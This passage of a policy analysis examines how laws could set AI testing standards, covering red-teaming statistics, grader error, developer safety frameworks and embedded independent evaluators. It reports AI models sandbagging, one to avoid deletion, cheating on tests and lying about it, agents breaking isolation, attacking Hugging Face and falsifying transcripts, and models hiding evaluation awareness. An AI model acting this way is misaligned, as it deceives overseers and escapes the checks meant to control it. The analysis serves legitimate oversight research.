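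| Access | The same access as the developer's own testers, and time with staff who can answer questions | A list of tools or account types |
| Time | A minimum number of working days before release | A total number of attempts |
| Computing budget | Results at several budgets, including the largest the testers can reasonably afford | A fixed cap |
| Attacks | Methods that have become known since the last test | An annex of 40 methods |
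| Records | Every prompt, answer, setting and abandoned run | A particular file format |

A law's wording on the computing budget can affect a test's result. AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for its easier capture-the-flag tasks, up to 50 million for the harder ones, and up to 100 million for its first ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving at the upper limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the model might have failed if a law had capped tests at 10 million. Reporting results at several budgets would show whether the model was still improving when the test ended.

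Access is hard to define. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, said that an auditor with a million documents could be as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But he and the law professor Lilian Edwards also worried that auditors who work alongside staff would become too friendly to criticise them. A rule could guarantee interviews with staff without requiring every auditor to work in the company's office.

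Even a sensible access rule may need revision. Krywko reports that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who appeared to be talking to them. A law requiring evaluators to identify themselves to the model could make the test less realistic.

Testers also have to keep a dangerous model inside its test environment. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US agencies led by CISA (cybersecurity) and the NSA (signals intelligence) published voluntary guidance on this in October 2026. A law could require containment but leave the technical controls to guidance, since a control that contains one model may not contain the next.

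Reporting duties are probably the safest to prescribe. The STREAM reporting standard's questions about a test's coverage, method and influence on decisions would apply equally to a test that does not exist yet. Good records can also make an old test useful again. Hong and colleagues had recorded each participant's progress, so they could look for smaller benefits from AI when almost nobody finished the main tasks. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by re-examining problems that a model had failed over 64 runs. A single published score would not have shown which problems those were.

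## Can a red-teaming result serve as a pass-or-fail standard?

Version 2 of the example clause lists no attacks, so it should go out of date more slowly than Version 1. It lets a developer release a model if the safeguards withstand a test in which attackers may use any method. A successful attack is strong evidence that a safeguard has a flaw, but a run of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that it has none. Companies and models may also perform differently when they can tell what a test measures.

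### Version 2 in practice

Suppose a developer submits a model in March. The regulator recruits ten people with the required degree and experience and gives them its confidential list of 20 questions and 40 hours each with the model. Eight testers get nothing useful, one gets two answers, and one gets two answers and a third that is missing one step.

The release now depends on whether that third answer is "complete". A biologist who could fill in the missing step might call it complete, but the developer would disagree. The regulator therefore needs a written definition of success, and someone to apply it, before the test starts.

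Because the limit of two answers applies to each tester separately, the model could pass even if the testers together got answers to all 20 questions. This would happen if each tester got two answers that no other tester got. A criminal group could divide up the work in the same way.

Ten testers are also very few. If one in ten people with these qualifications could defeat the safeguards, a random group of ten would include nobody who could 35 per cent of the time. A developer that could retry with new groups of ten would have a 72 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, without changing the model.

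### Four possible measures

Version 2 counts answers, but a regulator could set a pass mark for something else:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | What the model can do with its safeguards off | Whether the safeguards would prevent misuse |
| Attack success rate | How often a particular set of attacks works | Attacks that nobody tried, and how harmful each success was |
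| Expert effort | How long skilled people need to defeat a safeguard | How easily other people can then copy the method |
| Harm after release | The outcome the public cares about | Harm that is rare, delayed or hidden |

A capability score helps a regulator decide how much protection a model needs, but it would make an odd condition for release. A law that barred the release of every model above a certain score in biology would keep those models from legitimate researchers too, however good the safeguards were.

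An attack success rate is easy to calculate and to write into law. But it gives every success the same weight, so ten answers containing textbook facts would count for more than one working protocol.

Measuring expert effort comes closer to the purpose of a safeguard, which is to make misuse slow and difficult. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. That is progress, but if the earlier model took ten minutes, the later one took less than seven hours, which a determined attacker could easily spare. Only the first attacker has to spend that time, because anyone who reads about the method can copy it.

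A regulator cannot base a release decision on harm that occurs after release, but it could use that harm to justify a penalty or a recall. This might work for common harms that users report. For catastrophes, a year without one would be weak evidence that a model is safe, just as a decade without a major accident is weak evidence that the chemical industry is safe. An attacker would also have strong reasons to hide which model had helped.

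### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers make n attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 attempts without a success, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent. The true rate could be higher, but the testers would then have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes.

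| Attempts | Upper bound on the success rate if none succeeds | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | More than 99.9% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single attempt gets through a safeguard and n is the number of attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 gets through, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

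If the true success rate were at the upper bound of 0.3 per cent, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However many attempts the testers make, a test with no successes cannot rule out a 95 per cent chance that an attacker who makes the same number will succeed. To be confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts had at most a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

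Similar arithmetic applies to expert effort. Version 2 provides 400 hours of it in total. If testers discovered jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, even finding none in that time would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the average time to find one was at least 133 hours.

### Why attackers break the assumptions

These formulas assume that attempts resemble independent draws from one large pool, and that future attackers will draw from the same pool. Pollsters can come close to this by choosing voters at random, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks to choose from. Attackers also don't choose at random, because they drop attacks that fail, improve ones that nearly work and share ones that succeed.

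Suppose the testers try ten methods 100 times each and none works. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on those methods' success rate. But an eleventh method might work every time, and an attacker who found it would use only that one. The 1,000 attempts are also less informative than 1,000 independent ones, since a method that fails 50 times will probably fail the next 50.

An average can hide this problem even when the testers see some successes. Two models, each tested with 100 different harmful requests, could both have an attack success rate of 1 per cent for different reasons. On the first, every request has a 1 per cent chance of success. On the second, one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. An attacker who made the same request 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success on the first model, whichever request it was. On the second model,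 repeating a request would not change the result.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a milder version of this effect in experiments on two older open-weight models. Changing how the models generated their answers hardly affected the average success rate of a single attempt, which stayed at around 20 per cent except at the most extreme settings. But it gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, and the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose considerably. A regulator that measured only single-attempt success would have largely missed this increase.

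### When two success rates can be compared

A pass mark is a way of comparing models, because only those that meet it can enter the market. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them researchers at Microsoft, argue that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if two conditions are met. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the test must measure those quantities accurately.

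They illustrate the need for comparable quantities with a medical trial, where it would be wrong to compare the share of patients who survived two years on a new drug with the share who survived three years on an old one. An earlier study made a similar comparison when it reported that a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and an older one on 31 per cent. The study gave the new method 392 chances at each request but judged the older one on a single answer. A request that succeeds only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

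The requests must also represent the danger that the test is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that some were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model could therefore score badly on such a test by being helpful. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

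Somebody also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and with thousands of answers this is often another AI model. Its errors affect the result as follows:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally safe and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on both. Their figures imply these error rates:

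| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the grader counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

With a limit of 55 per cent, A would pass and B would fail. This example is invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Researchers in another study noticed that their graders often misread a safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

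Grading errors matter even more at the low rates that a law on catastrophic risk would need. If 0.1 per cent of answers are dangerous and the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 1.1 per cent, and most of the flagged answers will be harmless. Experts could recheck every flagged answer, but they would not see the dangerous ones the grader missed.

A regulator could meet both conditions by fixing the requests, the number of attempts at each and the definition of success, and by checking the grader separately on every model. The results would then be comparable, but the test would be fairly prescriptive and testers would be less free to adapt. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that produces no rate, which they note testers often use as an "existence proof" that a particular failure can happen. One verified example is enough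 for such a proof, however the testers found it.

### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is and a safeguard look stronger than it is. A jailbreak the testers had no time to develop will not appear in their results.

A red team can get more successes by repeating the same prompts, without devising a better attack. In an earlier study, one older model gave a single answer to each of the 160 prompts, and the success rate was 31 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model for 50 answers to each prompt, without any special jailbreak, and at least one answer succeeded for 83 per cent of the prompts. That was close to the 88 per cent that the earlier study reported for its most effective jailbreak. The studies used different graders, and Chouldechova and colleagues also changed a setting to make the answers more varied, so repetition does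 not account for the whole increase from 31 per cent.

A pass mark gives the developer a reason to prefer weak elicitation, with testers who meet the formal requirements but lack imagination and who work through a basic chat window. Version 2 limits this by specifying the testers' qualifications and hours, though a degree and a year's experience do not guarantee skill. The regulator could choose the testers itself and pay them a bonus for each verified success.

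It could also have the testers attack an older model with a known weakness, without telling them what the weakness is. If they cannot find it in their 40 hours, their failure to find one in the new model is weak evidence that it has none. Laboratories routinely check their methods this way, by running a sample that should test positive.

### Companies that build for the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

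Manufacturers can defeat a test without committing fraud. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating there too. The test had made the driver's side safer, but a good rating was little evidence that the car would protect a front-seat passenger.

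An AI developer could apply a stricter filter to accounts it knew belonged to the regulator's testers, much as cladding manufacturers sent a specially prepared wall to a fire test. Or it could make real improvements to its safeguards against the kinds of question the regulator asked, but neglect the rest.

Version 2 keeps its 20 questions confidential to prevent this. But testers who work through the developer's service have to type the questions into it, and the developer can read its logs. After the first test, the list is no longer secret from that developer. The regulator would need new questions for each test or have to run the model on computers the developer could not monitor.

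A developer could also pass Version 2 by blocking all biology questions. China's standard discourages this by limiting how often a model can refuse harmless questions, and Version 2 would need a similar limit if the legislature wanted biologists to be able to use the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. If the model then behaves more safely, the result will be too favourable even if the developer is honest. A model could also sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

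In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

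*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness had also risen in Chinese models, going from almost nothing to near the level of US models within a few months.

A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as before, so a figure of 96 per cent does not mean that 96 per cent of the results were wrong. A regulator needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed.

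Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

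*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

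peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single setting. It may also conflict less with the OpenAI study than it seems to, because the added line told the model roughly what the test measured as well as that it was a test. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, after showing almost no cheating in most of the tests designed to detect it. If that pattern holds up, a regulator that relied on such tests would overestimate the model's honesty.

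Anthropic has looked inside its models for the effect of evaluation awareness. Its audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator could not correct the score.

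Evaluation awareness probably matters less for Version 2 than for tests of how an agent behaves when left alone, because Version 2 partly tests filters that are separate from the model. A filter that only classifies text cannot reason about whether it is being tested. The model's own refusals are more likely to be affected.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to find out how a test scored them. OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity benchmark that required them to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden text, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and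 files.

About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the required text without doing the task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included that check.

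Some agents also tampered with the evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries. The cases it found were all small trials, but it could not rule out more extensive tampering.

The investigation had considerable limits. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they described those agents as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved, and their remit excluded events after 13 July. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says any unmarked redactions were unimportant to its conclusions.

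Less dramatic cheating appears to be common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in a UK AISI study had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its detected rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one test that was accidentally impossible, a model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

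Cheating of this kind usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution in a test of dangerous abilities. Sandbagging makes the model look less capable, so the test may understate the danger. A regulator that sees only the final score cannot tell whether either has happened, and reading the transcript may not be enough if agents can alter it. The regulator would at least need a record that the model under test could not access, and someone to check before the test that the tasks were possible.

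### Testing without notice

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by testing cars on the open road instead of reproducing the official test. A regulator could similarly open ordinary customer accounts and test a model after release without telling the developer. If the model answered requests through those accounts that it had refused in the official test, the regulator would have good evidence of a problem, whether the cause was the company, the model or a later change to a filter.

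A tester's anonymity may affect the model's behavior as well as the company's. In the Transluce research that Krywko described, models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, so a tester who seems to be an ordinary customer may get a more realistic result.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to observe a model when it does not expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced by having people review a sample of ordinary conversations: "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Few ordinary users try to make a biological weapon, so a random sample would probably contain no such attempt. Undisclosed tests avoid this problem because the testers supply the attacks, but realistic scenarios are hard to create. A model may detect from the content that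 a scenario is artificial, even when the account looks normal.

A regulator could also require developers to measure the difference between tests and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to do. That measurement would help officials decide how much weight to give a developer's test results, though not results for an ability that no customer had yet tried to misuse.

### Deeper access

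A model's answers alone are a poor basis for a pass-or-fail decision. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, argues that a model's awareness of being tested undermines the evidence from tests, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing that awareness. Testers may be able to detect it if they have access to the model's written reasoning or internal activity.

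Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to their thinking, however. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions. Models can also do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

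Anthropic got its 43 per cent figure from tools that examine a model's internal activity and so do not depend on what the model writes. But another AI model judges the readings and could make mistakes. For now, this kind of access seems more useful for deciding that a result is unreliable than for calculating what it should have been.

### Several measures together

It would be harder for a developer to tailor a model to several different tests than to one. A regulator might therefore combine a score for the model's capabilities without safeguards, the success rate of known attacks, and the time experts needed to find a new attack. If known attacks almost never worked but an expert broke the safeguards in an afternoon, the developer had probably trained the model against the known attacks.

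Requiring a model to pass every test makes it more likely that an acceptable model will fail. If each of five independent tests wrongly failed an acceptable model 5 per cent of the time, the model would fail at least one of them 23 per cent of the time. The regulator could let a good result on one test compensate for a bad result on another, but developers would then concentrate on the easiest test. Adding more tests would do little about a problem that they all shared, such as a model that could recognise each of them as a test.

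A more practical approach is to treat disagreement between results as a reason to investigate, as FSIS did when a plant failed its Salmonella tests. The regulator would not need a formula for combining the results, but it would need staff who could interpret them.

### Where a pass mark could work

Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for single-purpose tools but doubt them for models with many purposes. A pass mark for one well-defined behaviour of a general model falls somewhere between these two cases.

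A pass mark would work well for their example of a chatbot that should give details of a crisis hotline. Most people who ask about self-harm are not trying to defeat the test, so a sample of real requests, with personal details removed, would resemble future ones. If the chatbot responded correctly to all 3,000 requests in a random sample, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that it failed less than 0.1 per cent of the time in similar conversations. A grader could check for the hotline number with few errors, and the regulator could draw a fresh sample every month.

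For biological misuse, the requests come from adversaries and a single failure could matter enormously. A rule could still make use of the fact that a success proves more than a failure does. It might say:

> A developer may not release a frontier model if independent testers, within 400 hours of work on the version intended for release, find a method that repeatedly gets correct and complete answers to any question on the regulator's list. If they find no such method, that does not by itself show that the safeguards are adequate.

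This clause closes the loophole that let ten testers collect all 20 answers between them, and the word "repeatedly" guards against flukes and grading errors. The developer also gets no certificate of safety under the clause, so it would still have to justify its safeguards in other ways.

Red-teaming can measure how long a safeguard holds, but a legislature still has to decide how long is enough. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in several hours in the better-protected of the two model generations that the UK government compared. If that jailbreak produced the answers on the list, a 400-hour standard would have kept even the improved model off the market. A five-hour standard might have let it through, but the public would have learned little from that pass about whether the model could withstand an attacker who spent a whole weekend on it.

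## What makes a company's own testing plan more than paperwork?

Version 3 of the example clause requires each developer to plan, carry out and record its own testing, but sets no pass mark. Most frontier developers already have a similar safety framework, but some commitments are loose, and the companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept them. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that outside checks work much better when companies neither choose nor pay their own auditors. AI developers still choose their assessors and control much of what those assessors can see and publish.

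### Version 3 in practice

Suppose a developer writes its first analysis in January. It expects two kinds of attacker, a student working alone and a small group with some laboratory training, and assumes that both would use its chat site. It hires five biologists and three jailbreak specialists for three weeks and explains in writing why it chose them. In the second week, one specialist gets a dangerous answer by spreading the request over several conversations. The developer adds a filter, the specialist tries again and fails, and the developer records the attack, the fix and the retest.

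An inspector would find nothing missing, even though the analysis left out business customers, who connect their own software to the model and could spread a request over hundreds of accounts. The retest covered one specialist's method and no variants of it. The clause also does not say that the retest must come before release, so the developer could have released the model first.

A developer could make all these mistakes in good faith or on purpose to save time, and its paperwork would look the same.

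### What developers promise to test

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, compares the frameworks that twelve developers had published by December 2025:

| Commitment | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates to the framework | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
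| When or how often to evaluate | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Elicitation of the model's full abilities | 7 |

Seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) committed in their frameworks to thorough elicitation, testing at stated times and holding back a release in some circumstances. xAI's framework had thresholds and conditions for stopping a release but no commitment on elicitation or timing, so a model could stay below a threshold because nobody had tried hard to elicit its capabilities. NVIDIA's had conditions for stopping development but no thresholds.

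OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR surveyed, is one of the more complete plans. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human help. At that level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

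Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are open to argument, much like "undue dampness" in New Zealand's building code. OpenAI does specify a baseline, measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline moved forward each year, it would come to include other companies' models that a novice could already use, and each new model would seem to add less. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A developer could read that wording as permission to ignore any help that a rival's model already gives.

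### How a plan can be hollow

A developer can leave a threat out of its analysis, as some meat plants did with germs that inspectors later found in their products. The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks that always need attention. In METR's summary, only Google DeepMind's framework had a counterpart for all four. Cohere's covered malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, but not biological weapons. Some omissions may be reasonable, since a weaker model may pose little biological risk. But outsiders can judge an omission only if the developer explains it, and Version 3 does not require an explanation.

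Testing only at the end of development also misses threats. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught them. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, and testing the model alone would not reveal, for example, that the company's monitoring misses some uses of it.

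Even a thorough test achieves little if the company does nothing with the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Three of the twelve frameworks, those of Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA, had no conditions for stopping a release.

Where a threshold does have consequences, the company usually decides whether a model has crossed it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of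 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models at the time posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This dispute concerned automated research, but a similar one could arise over a biology threshold. Without METR's review, the public would not have known how close the decision was.

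A developer can also change a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, describes a more recent case in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements for narrower access and presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the company will treat the agreements as a step towards the full access Altman pledged.

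All frameworks need updates, so a law cannot simply forbid changes. It could instead hold each release to the plan in force when testing began, so that a developer could weaken its plan only for later models. Someone would still have to compare the plan with what the developer did. An inspector who asked only whether the documents existed, as many did under California's workplace safety rule, would miss all these problems.

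### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing work to a more lenient one.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment on 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one:

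| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | No systematic ones | Independent technicians repeated a random sample of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

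Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the false reports came mainly from bad incentives rather than a lack of skill.

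The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it does not show how much each one contributed. It also involved measurements that a technician can repeat with similar equipment. Two honest red teams, however, could attack the same model and get different results, so comparing two numbers would not be enough to check a red-team exercise. A second team could repeat a sample of the logged attacks and then look for new ones.

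Re-checks deter false reports only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an auditor expects a favourable report to bring in $1 million of future work, and the regulator re-checks one audit in five. If re-checks always exposed a false report, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to make lying unprofitable. If they exposed only half of false reports, it would have to exceed $10 million. Losing accreditation might cost a small auditing firm that much.

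### Outsiders inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

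A report METR published that November shows how much redaction can matter. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

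Readers cannot check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, so a company can have a good reason to withhold the evidence that matters most.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded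 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and interviews; Anthropic could refuse requests | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
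| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and staff remarks that it will not formally confirm | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can disclose about this | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions and refusals limited its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

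Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a careless remark from being published as a finding, but it could also suppress an employee's warning that the company had skipped a test. In that case, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might not learn of a problem until OpenAI releases the model, if it ever does. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on it, but the public would not necessarily know whether it had.

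The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, sets a higher standard. Its more than 100 signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation over unflattering findings. They say companies should redact only temporarily, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. They also want companies to bring in several organisations and let them disagree in public.

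Two months after its chief executive signed the letter, Transluce accepted a pilot with access it describes as not comparable to an employee's. An evaluator that can only ask for access has little bargaining power, and a legal right of access would give it more. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may help, but compliance is a narrower question than whether a developer's safeguards work.

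### Conflicts of interest without payment

METR took no money from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But an assessor can depend on a company in other ways. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company he is assessing. Halfway through, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that if his report is critical, he will lose the job offer and won't be invited to evaluate again.

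Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, would not prevent this. He says it overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access. He also objects that donors to evaluation organisations may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

His example is invented, and a possible conflict of interest does not show that any particular report was biased. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about its own threshold, which an evaluator under the company's influence would probably have avoided. Still, the old system in Gujarat failed because auditors needed the plants' future business, and AI evaluators similarly need companies' future cooperation.

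*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

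The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This is the closest AI proposal to the central fund in Gujarat. To copy the Gujarat experiment more fully, the clearinghouse would also have to assign evaluators to companies and recheck some of their work.

### How much an audit can establish

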